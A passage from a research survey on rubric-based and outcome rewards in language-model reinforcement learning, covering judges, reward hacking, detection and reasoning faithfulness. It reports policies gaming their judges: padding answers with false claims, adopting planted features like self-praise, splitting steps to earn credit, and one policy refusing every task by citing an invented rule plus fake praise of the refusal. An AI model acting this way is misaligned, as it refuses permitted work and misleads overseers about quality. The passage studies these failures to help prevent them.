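Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the mix of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about accuracy or about leaving something out carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to 42.5%, while its score on the accuracy and omission criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

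Longer responses also contained more false claims. When the policy met more of the presence criteria on a given prompt, it tended to make more false claims. The share of its claims that were false hardly changed, so it seems to have made more claims overall. This is still worse for a patient, who has more false statements to contend with.

The judges without the rubrics still had criteria to follow. Their instructions named five qualities to rate, including conciseness, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. These instructions are themselves a general rubric, one that penalizes what the policy had learned to do. No physicians took part in the comparison, so it is unclear how many would also have preferred the original. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss than the fall in conciseness. On HealthBench's prompts, the same policy's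 responses lengthened less and its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 here.

Fixing this problem means changing the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, reweighting existing criteria or updating rubrics during training, but they tested none of these. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training begins, because remedies applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place.

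### Stronger judges

The strong verifier reduced the harm from both causes. It gave credit wrongly far less often. Overall quality, rated without the rubrics, still fell, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Even the best of the four trained policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original model when the judge had no rubric. A strong verifier also costs much more to run, and training needs a verdict on every rollout.

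Letting a judge reason before it gives a score can make it stronger. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the large model gpt-oss-120b as the standard for the other judges. The large model scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce the scores. Some gave the score directly. Others were first trained to imitate the large model's written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for scoring close to it. Liu and colleagues used these small judges to train three policies with GRPO and had the large model evaluate the results on 1,000 new prompts.

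All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking. Most reached the top score of 9 from the judge used in training, while the scores from the large model rose and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the large model, made it slightly more accurate but didn't prevent the fall.

The large model's scores for policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising, with a sharp increase after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 outputs from the policy that began as Llama-3.1-8B and found that none did the task. Each output refused the request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added text that looked like an independent assessment praising the refusal. They rewrote the large model's instructions several times to warn against this trick, but it still gave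 high scores.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, this small policy won 89.6% of the time, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses reached 86.2% there, using similar tricks. The other two policies trained with the single-response judges scored lower on Arena-Hard. The evidence for some of the gains in the previous section, including those of RRC and the keyword reward, also comes partly from Arena-Hard scores, which can't show by themselves that the writing improved.

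A judge's agreement with the large model on a fixed set of responses did not predict these results. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 on an agreement measure with a maximum of 100, but the large model's scores for policies trained with that judge fell. The reasoning judge with only 4 billion parameters scored 85.9, and the large model's scores for its policies stayed high. Reasoning judges that had not been trained to imitate the large model's reasoning scored 85.1 and 86.0, but their policies failed in the same way as those trained with non-reasoning judges. Imitation probably gave the small judges the large model's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that learned to exploit a small judge could also exploit the large model.

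This weakens any test in which the evaluator resembles the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced the risk by requiring judges from three model families to agree, but models from different companies can still share a weakness. Liu and colleagues' result doesn't show how well such tricks transfer between models from different companies, because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI.

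### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric at every step but not the judge. A criterion that earns credit at every step gives the policy a stable target to exploit. For example, if the policy finds that a tidy summary always satisfies "well organized", training reinforces the summary on every prompt with that criterion. Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria each time it computes the reward, always keeping at least three. It scores all rollouts in a group on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria.

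Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, randomly removing criteria shrinks every rollout's expected advantage by the same factor. The removal mainly adds noise, and it adds more when the advantage depends on a single criterion. Suppose one rollout is 4 points ahead of its group's average on one criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both are 2 points ahead on average. But the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the update favours broad improvement more reliably than improvement on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition. It also implies that the policy still gains on average by exploiting any criterion that the judge credits too easily.

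The policies were Qwen3 models trained on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge, then evaluated on unseen prompts from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, provided the trusted score. Without dropout, the largest policy's trusted score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table gives the average trusted score over steps 400 to 600, after hacking had begun.

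| Parameters in the policy | Field | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At least one dropout rate helped in every row of the results, and the method needs no extra calls to the judge. Removing 60% of the criteria did worse than removing none in the one setting Yang and colleagues tried, probably because too little of the rubric remained. POW3R, an alternative that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's rollouts differ most, also did worse than ordinary training, scoring 27.0% in medicine with the largest policy.

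The smaller gains may be chance, because nearly every setting was run only once. In the one repeated setting, medicine with the 4-billion-parameter policy, 50% dropout scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The gains from Block Dropout are uncertain for the same reason. This variant removes similarly worded criteria together so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same shortcut. Yang and colleagues report that it beat ordinary dropout in all six settings, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain comes from the later pair of runs in the repeated setting. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

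Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the largest policy's trusted score fell 21.5 points without dropout, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. With 50% dropout, it fell 16.4 points from its peak, to about 53%. Stopping near the peak of training without dropout would therefore have been better than training on with dropout. Finding that peak requires a signal other than the training judge's score, and the stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token.

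### Checking criteria with programs

Some criteria in an open-ended task have exact answers, such as the dose of a drug or the date of a study. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to extract the relevant value from the response, and a program then compares it with the correct value. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. A judge handles the remaining criteria. The method, called RLR³, also uses a form of gate that withholds the whole reward if the response clearly fails an essential criterion.

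Yu and colleagues tested the scoring on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately defective ones. Accuracy on the ordinary responses was about 95% with or without the programs. The difference appeared in how often defective responses got credit:

| Type of defective response | With programs | Without programs |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
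| Written to fool the scorer | 18.0% | 21.2% |

These reductions are modest, and nearly a fifth of the responses written to fool the scorer still succeeded. The program checks only the value that the extracting model gives it, so a response that misleads the extractor also passes the program's check. On the responses written to fool the scorer, false credit was more common for criteria with programs (21.4%) than for criteria left to the judge (13.7%).

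Training with RLR³ beat training with rewards for the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks. This supports the use of rubrics, but isolating the effect of the programs would require training a second policy with a judge scoring every criterion. The tasks were questions about images, such as reading charts or solving geometry problems. Programs could check about 61% of the criteria used to train the scorer, but a rubric for the nurse's dilemma might have no criteria that a program could check.

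### Detecting hacking and stopping in time

If a reward remains exploitable, a developer can still watch for the point at which the policy starts to exploit it. That point is hard to verify in ordinary training because nobody knows the true quality of each response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment, CHERRL, with a known flaw. The reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response has a planted feature:

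$$r = r_{\text{judge}} + 0.5\, b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. Hacking begins, by their definition, when the bonus has opened a clear gap between the two scores and the feature has become common among high-scoring responses.

They planted each feature in two datasets and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each combination. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature had accompanied good responses early in training. In the instruction-following data, the odds of self-praise appearing were about half as high in good responses as in poor ones, and hacking started at step 478. The planted words were slightly more common in good responses, and hacking started at step 116. This pattern rests on only six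 runs, but it suggests that policies most readily exploit features that resemble good work.

The damage could be large. On HealthBench, training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted flaw raised it to 47.4. The harm didn't always show in Arena-Hard scores. The instruction-following policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a flaw.

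Wang and colleagues built RHDA, a language-model agent that automatically estimates when hacking starts. It reads saved prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how common it is, and narrows down when it took hold. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed hacking in three of the six runs. General coding agents also found it in all six, but estimated the start less accurately.

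These conditions favour a detector because each run had one planted flaw with a fixed bonus, whereas an ordinary judge has many weak, overlapping preferences. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the results don't measure the false-alarm rate. RHDA identifies the shortcut and the step but does not repair the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no judge at all, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write responses. They then compare the log-probability that the policy gives those responses without the rubric and with it:

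$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

where x is the prompt, C the rubric, y a response written with the rubric in view, and |y| its length in tokens. If a response averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its contribution is −0.3. As the policy learns to write as though it had seen the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

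The comparison is useful because even the untrained model could follow a rubric placed in its instructions. In medicine, the panel scored it 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training verifier's score kept rising almost to the end, even with the weak verifier, so it didn't indicate when to stop. Stopping by the gap gave only a small benefit, though. In the medical runs with the weak verifier and three sizes of policy, it lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the verifier's score was highest.

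The gap measures progress towards responses that satisfy the rubric, including any errors in it. In the strong medical run, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training. However, judges without rubrics rated that checkpoint more than a point below the original model.

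## Does rewarding only the answer teach a model to reason well?

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a policy gets no direct credit for reasoning well and can't raise its reward with reasoning that merely looks good. Training may still improve the reasoning indirectly, if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

### The case that it does

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this idea into a theorem about GRPO. They count a chain of thought as correct, or sound, if it is logically accurate and complete. Suppose that a share p of the policy's rollouts for a prompt contain sound reasoning. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability a, and unsound reasoning reaches it with probability b. A right answer earns 1 and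 a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward in a large group is

$$\mu = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

GRPO subtracts this average from every reward. The average result for each kind of reasoning is

$$\text{sound: } a - \mu = (1-p)(a-b) \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } b - \mu = -p\,(a-b)$$

If sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the correct answer, it earns more than the mean reward on average, and unsound reasoning earns less. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation changes their size but not their sign, so training favours sound reasoning on average.

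For example, suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.3, and 40% of the rollouts are sound. The mean reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. On average, sound rollouts score 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36 above the mean, and unsound rollouts score 0.54 − 0.3 = 0.24 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.50, gives average advantages of +0.72 and −0.48.

Rewarding only the answer can still reinforce unsound reasoning in individual rollouts. Out of 100 rollouts, 36 of the 40 sound ones and 18 of the 60 unsound ones would reach the right answer. A third of the right answers would come from unsound reasoning, and each would get the same advantage as one from sound reasoning. Training would discourage unsound reasoning overall only because the other 42 unsound rollouts would reach wrong answers.

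The proof assumes that a exceeds b, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the logical habits a model acquires in pretraining. It also assumes a large group of answers, some right and some wrong. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning rises steadily, but the algebra does not prove this, since a and b can change during training and an update for one prompt also affects the others. They acknowledge that training may reinforce a bad habit if it happens to produce right answers.

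The algebra isn't specific to soundness. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why chains of thought grow during training. The algebra also applies to shortcuts. Suppose a few of the unsound rollouts in the example use a trick that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Unsound rollouts as a whole still average −0.24, but those that use the trick average 0.80 − 0.54 = +0.26, so training makes the trick more common.

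To test the theorem, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by the DAPO recipe. A common measure, Pass@K, counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. By this measure, the base model catches up as K grows, which has led some researchers to argue that training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if a judge also accepted its reasoning. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model then stayed ahead even with 1,024 attempts, because the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. In one geometry problem, its solution treated a rhombus as a square but still reached the correct answer, 480.

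The advantage was small on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics questions. The judge had only 8 billion parameters and sometimes judged the same chain of thought differently, so Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each one.

They also repeated the training, and the share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise in the first few steps. But after 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, while a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The theorem explains why an outcome reward does little to correct the flawed reasoning. When b approaches 1, the gap between a and b nearly disappears, and a group with only right answers produces no update.

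### Right answers from bad reasoning

The format of a question can raise b. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer by chance more often when there are only a few options. A random guess is right a quarter of the time with four options, and half the time if the question about the 82-year-old patient's blood thinner allows only yes or no. Adding options lowers b, especially if the wrong ones are plausible enough for flawed reasoning to lead to them.

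On some problems, the policy produces hardly any sound reasoning for the reward to reinforce. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. After training, a model with half a billion parameters improved on 25.6% of these problems but still solved another 30.2% less than 10% of the time, even though it had occasionally been rewarded for answering them correctly. Giving every problem the same proportion of right answers in each group of sampled responses did not close the gap between the two sets, and neither did loosening GRPO's clipping or removing its drift penalty.

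Chen and colleagues found that correct answers to the unlearned problems often came with incoherent or mistaken reasoning. The parameter changes computed from these answers also had little in common with those from other problems. A lucky answer earns the full reward even though the reasoning behind it may not work on other problems.

Wen and colleagues tested only mathematics, so applying the theorem to open-ended tasks is an inference. In such tasks, a and b become the average scores a judge gives to answers reached by sound and unsound reasoning. A judge that sees only the advice to take the blood thinner may score it about the same whether the policy considered the patient's falls and kidneys or followed a hint in the question. If the averages are 0.80 and 0.75, and 40% of rollouts are sound, answers reached by sound reasoning score on average only 0.03 above the overall mean, compared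 with 0.36 in the earlier example. Random variation in the judge's scores could easily hide a difference that small.

The judge could also give higher scores to answers reached by unsound reasoning. Suppose it scores confident answers higher, and careful reasoning leads to more cautious ones, so that answers from sound reasoning average 0.6 and those from unsound reasoning average 0.7. The overall mean is then 0.66. Relative to that mean, sound reasoning gets −0.06 and unsound reasoning gets +0.04, so training makes the policy reason worse. Showing the judge the reasoning may not solve this. Pan and colleagues report that reward models can give high scores to plausible explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer, because the reward models receive only the text.

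### Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on the outcome reward. They ask whether the model's answer depends on its chain of thought, and whether a reader could follow it to the answer.

Their first measure, causal importance, tests what happens when the reasoning is cut short. They keep only the first k tokens of a chain of thought, make the model answer at once, and record the probability of its original answer. They compare this probability, p with index k, with the probability after the full chain of T tokens:

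$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same. If the answer is as probable after the first few words as at the end, causal importance is close to zero, and the rest of the reasoning made no difference. If the probability stays at 0.1 for half the chain and then jumps to 0.9, causal importance is about 0.27 bits.

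The second measure is sufficiency. Yu and colleagues delete any statement of the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct, so a clear argument for a wrong answer can score well on both.

One study used GRPO with an outcome reward to train Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of generated puzzle, including sudoku, matrix manipulation and geometry. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy improved less, sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks. Tasks that scored high on these measures before training also tended to score high afterward.

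On a small sudoku, the trained model restated the rules, said it would deduce the missing numbers, and then gave its answer without writing out any deduction. A Llama model trained on another number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the policy trained to reason was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the policy trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is stronger evidence than the two measures alone because it shows that the model could learn the first set of tasks just as well without writing any reasoning.

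### Two remedies

One remedy is a little supervised training before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks where both measures were near zero. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write worked solutions and trained the policy to imitate the reasoning in them. They then continued training with the ordinary outcome reward. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

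| Worked solutions imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Yu and colleagues left out the separate final answer, hoping to teach a way of reasoning rather than the task itself. But worked steps still show how to do the task, so the gain probably comes from learning both.

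The other remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \cdot \text{sufficiency} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta \cdot \text{causal importance}$$

Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, but sufficiency still rose when Yu and colleagues measured it with such repetitions removed.

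Setting both α and β to 1 worked best. These weights give a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning the same reward as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. Some of the resulting chains of thought were more detailed but still nonsensical. In a puzzle about the fewest swaps needed to rearrange a string, the policy trained for sufficiency counted ten swaps for each of two possible patterns and concluded that the minimum was −1.

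Rewarding causal importance can also discourage useful reasoning. The formula gives a higher score when the answer becomes probable only at the end, so a policy loses credit if it finds the answer halfway through and spends the rest of the chain checking it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CRoS* that such rewards can lead to less informative reasoning and less self-correction. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two puzzle tasks and tested it on 500 problems from five others. Accuracy was 37.0% before training, 41.8% with the outcome reward alone, 43.8% with sufficiency added, and 34.2% with causal importance added.

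Their alternative keeps every reasoning step but shuffles the order, then measures how much less probable the answer becomes. It reached 46.8%. With 500 problems, the 3-point lead over sufficiency could be chance, but the 7.6-point loss from causal importance is less likely to be. In *Why2Speak* (2026), rewarding a policy for depending on its reasoning did not make that reasoning more faithful, possibly because a policy can come to need some text before its answer without using its content. Repeated runs with the same reward also differed more than runs with different rewards.

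### Do the two results conflict?

The results of Wen and colleagues and of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues are compatible. Wen and colleagues measured whether the written reasoning was correct, while Yu and colleagues measured whether the model used it and whether a reader could recover the answer from it. A model can write correct reasoning for an answer it had already reached, and it can also rely heavily on reasoning that contains mistakes.

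The theorem's assumption also seems to fail on many of the puzzles. If a model can find the answer without its written reasoning, the quality of that reasoning doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Then a equals b, and the reward favors neither good nor bad reasoning. Neither team measured a and b on these puzzles, but the comparison with direct answers supports this explanation. So does a further test by Yu and colleagues on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where working through the steps presumably matters more. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Both reasoning measures improved with an accuracy gain of only 45 points, so the 50-point threshold seems to be a pattern in one set of puzzles rather than a general rule.

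Equal values of a and b explain why reasoning might fail to improve, but not why it got worse. Perhaps a small model makes mistakes when it writes out a matrix operation step by step, so rollouts with vague reasoning are right more often. Model size may also matter. Wen and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model. Yu and colleagues found that sufficiency generally rose in a 7-billion-parameter model, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks.

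Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied outcome rewards in a more controlled experiment, where right answers depend on the steps. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, they trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of rewriting rules. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". It could also learn to go directly from "bae" to "a", a valid shortcut that never appeared in its pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce long strings to a target symbol. It was rewarded for reaching the target in the right format, even if some of the steps broke the rules.

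Many problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. The model trained with GRPO learned to solve such problems with valid shortcuts and made few invalid steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed rollouts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. The model trained this way kept making many invalid steps.

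They explain the difference by counting how often a feature, such as a particular invalid step, appears in right and wrong rollouts. In a group of G rollouts with n right answers, GRPO reinforces the feature if this difference is positive and suppresses it if the difference is negative:

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Here k⁺ is the number of right rollouts with the feature and k⁻ the number of wrong ones. Suppose two of four rollouts are right, and an invalid step appears in one right rollout and both wrong ones. The difference is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on only the right rollouts, so the model learns to copy the step along with everything else in them. The formula leads to the same conclusion as the theorem but applies to any feature, so it also shows how a bad shortcut can spread if it is more common in right rollouts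 than in wrong ones.

The paper's main text implies that the model saw only the string, but according to the appendix, it also saw the target symbol. If so, the model could have earned the full reward with a single invalid step straight to the target. The low number of invalid steps may therefore mean only that the policy never found this shortcut.

Models learned the shortcuts only if they had seen several reductions in a row during pretraining. Seeing a similar number scattered among other steps was not enough. This fits the findings of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues that reasoning which began well tended to end well, and that a few dozen worked solutions made a large difference.

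Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. After supervised training on single steps, the model learned valid shortcuts through GRPO and could apply them to circuits with new variable names. It also applied a closely related shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 cases, although training had never required it. On a rule with a different structure, it failed in all 11 cases. The model had learned a reusable method from the outcome reward, but only for a narrow family of problems. Training may also leave much of a model's internal processing unchanged. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training improves arithmetic by changing the probabilities of outputs, without reshaping how the model internally represents reasoning errors.

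All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, and their methods are hard to apply to cases like the nurse's dilemma. Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify each step as valid or invalid because they had written the rules, but moral argument has no such rules. Causal importance could be measured from the probability of "report it at once", but much of a response's value lies in its reasons, which can be worded in many ways. A policy rewarded for sufficiency might learn to leave out the case for loyalty to the colleague, because a reader can recover the verdict more easily from a one-sided argument.

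## How can the quality of reasoning be scored, and is it worth the cost?

A reasoning-quality reward is meant to measure directly whether the reasoning is good, which neither sufficiency nor causal importance shows. It can also give different parts of a response different credit, which an outcome reward can't do. If a policy sets up a problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last step, GRPO with an outcome reward makes the correct early steps less likely along with the mistake.

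### Models trained on step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers train it on solutions, usually to mathematical problems, in which each step is labelled correct or incorrect. The labels come from people or automatic estimates. Once trained, the model can score a new solution without being given the correct answer.

DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 but decided against them, and gave three reasons in its 2025 report. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, policies learn to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer to keep up takes more compute and complicates the training. The company found process reward models useful for choosing among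 finished responses, but thought their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra compute.

A later pilot experiment supports the third reason. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a fixed process reward model. The policy almost stopped putting its final answers in the required box and solved only 4.3% of the test problems, compared with 40.8% for a policy trained with an outcome reward. Adding the outcome reward to the step scores didn't prevent the collapse. The pilot had only three runs per setting, but the difference is too large to be chance.

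*Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues) combines the step scores into one number per response to try to prevent such exploitation. Its weighted average gives more weight to steps that come early or score well, and another factor lowers the reward for long solutions. This weighting can hide a serious error. For example, if three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, a plain average is 0.63, but the formula gives about 0.89 before the adjustment for length. Any substantial penalty for the mistake then has to come from the separate reward for a correct answer.

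With this combination, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.7% to 36.7%, and training cost about $38. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to two or three of them. Every token in a response again gets the same advantage, so the update can't favour good steps over bad ones.

### Penalizing from the first error onward

A process reward model's exact scores are hard to interpret, since nobody knows whether a given step deserves 0.6 or 0.7. The location of the first mistake is more objective, and benchmarks for these models test whether they can find it. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the model only to locate the first mistake.

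Of 3,000 incorrect rollouts, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the first error came about a third of the way through on average. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, all 32 of the policy's attempts failed, but at least one continuation from the correct opening of a failed attempt succeeded. This test overstates the value of the openings because the policy wrote 32 continuations from each one. A problem could get about a thousand further attempts this way, and some of that many fresh attempts might have succeeded too.

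Their method, VPPO, gives each token the following credit before subtracting the group's average:

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha & \text{if the answer is wrong and the token is in the rewarded opening} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5. Suppose two of four rollouts are right, and in each wrong one the rewarded opening makes up 40% of the tokens. The wrong rollouts then average 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 per token, and the group averages (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6. Subtracting the group average gives +0.4 for tokens in the right rollouts, −0.1 for tokens in the rewarded openings, and −0.6 for the remaining tokens in the wrong rollouts. For a model that already had instruction training, they raised any negative value in the opening to zero, so only the later text was penalized.

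If all four rollouts are wrong, the average is 0.2. The openings get +0.3 and the rest gets −0.2, whereas ordinary GRPO would give no learning signal for the group. Liu and colleagues analyze an idealized tree of possible solutions with H steps and few correct paths. They prove that learning from an outcome reward takes at least about 2ᴴ/H samples in this tree, ignoring logarithmic factors, while learning from their reward takes at most about H. The proof helps explain why partial credit matters most on hard problems, but real solutions are less regular than the tree.

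The policy soon learned to exploit the first version. The program identified steps by the words "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, so the policy could split a long step containing an error into many short ones and earn credit for more of the text before the error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by leaving the last part of the correct opening unrewarded. They made the unrewarded part as long as the prompt, measured in tokens, because that length worked best, though they had no theoretical reason for it. As a result, some correct text gets the same penalty as the error.

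They compared VPPO with an ordinary outcome reward and two earlier ways of using step-level judgements. The table gives average accuracy (%) on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Use of step-level judgements | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, outcome reward only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Average step score mixed into the reward | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Partial credit for the share of correct steps | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
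| Separate credit for the correct opening | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Mixing the average step score into the reward did worse than using no step scores, so their benefit depends on how the reward uses them. VPPO gained 1.4 to 1.9 points over the outcome reward. It still needs a correct answer to check against, because it looks for a first error only in rollouts that the verifier has rejected.

It also assumes that reasoning goes wrong at one identifiable point and that the text after it deserves less credit. That assumption fits a calculation better than it fits the nurse's dilemma. A response about the nurse might omit the colleague at first and discuss her properly two paragraphs later, so penalizing everything after the omission would discourage the correction.

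### Scoring the whole trace on named dimensions

Nobody has to define a step if the scorer assesses the whole chain of thought at once. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, do this with the Dimension-level Reward Model, or DRM. Despite its name, DRM combines several measures:

- Confidence is the average log-probability that the policy gives the tokens of its reasoning, plus the sum of the log-probabilities of its answer's tokens.
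- Relevance comes from a model with 8 billion parameters that ranks texts. It assesses how well the reasoning fits the question, any supporting documents and the answer.
- Coherence comes from a general reward model with 70 billion parameters, which rates the reasoning as a piece of writing.

The program normalizes the scores within their group and adds them with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. GRPO can use the resulting advantage alone or add it to the advantage from an outcome reward. Either way, every token in a response gets the same credit. Scoring a response requires no correct answer and no new labels, since the models already exist, but Wang and colleagues used a validation set to choose the weights.

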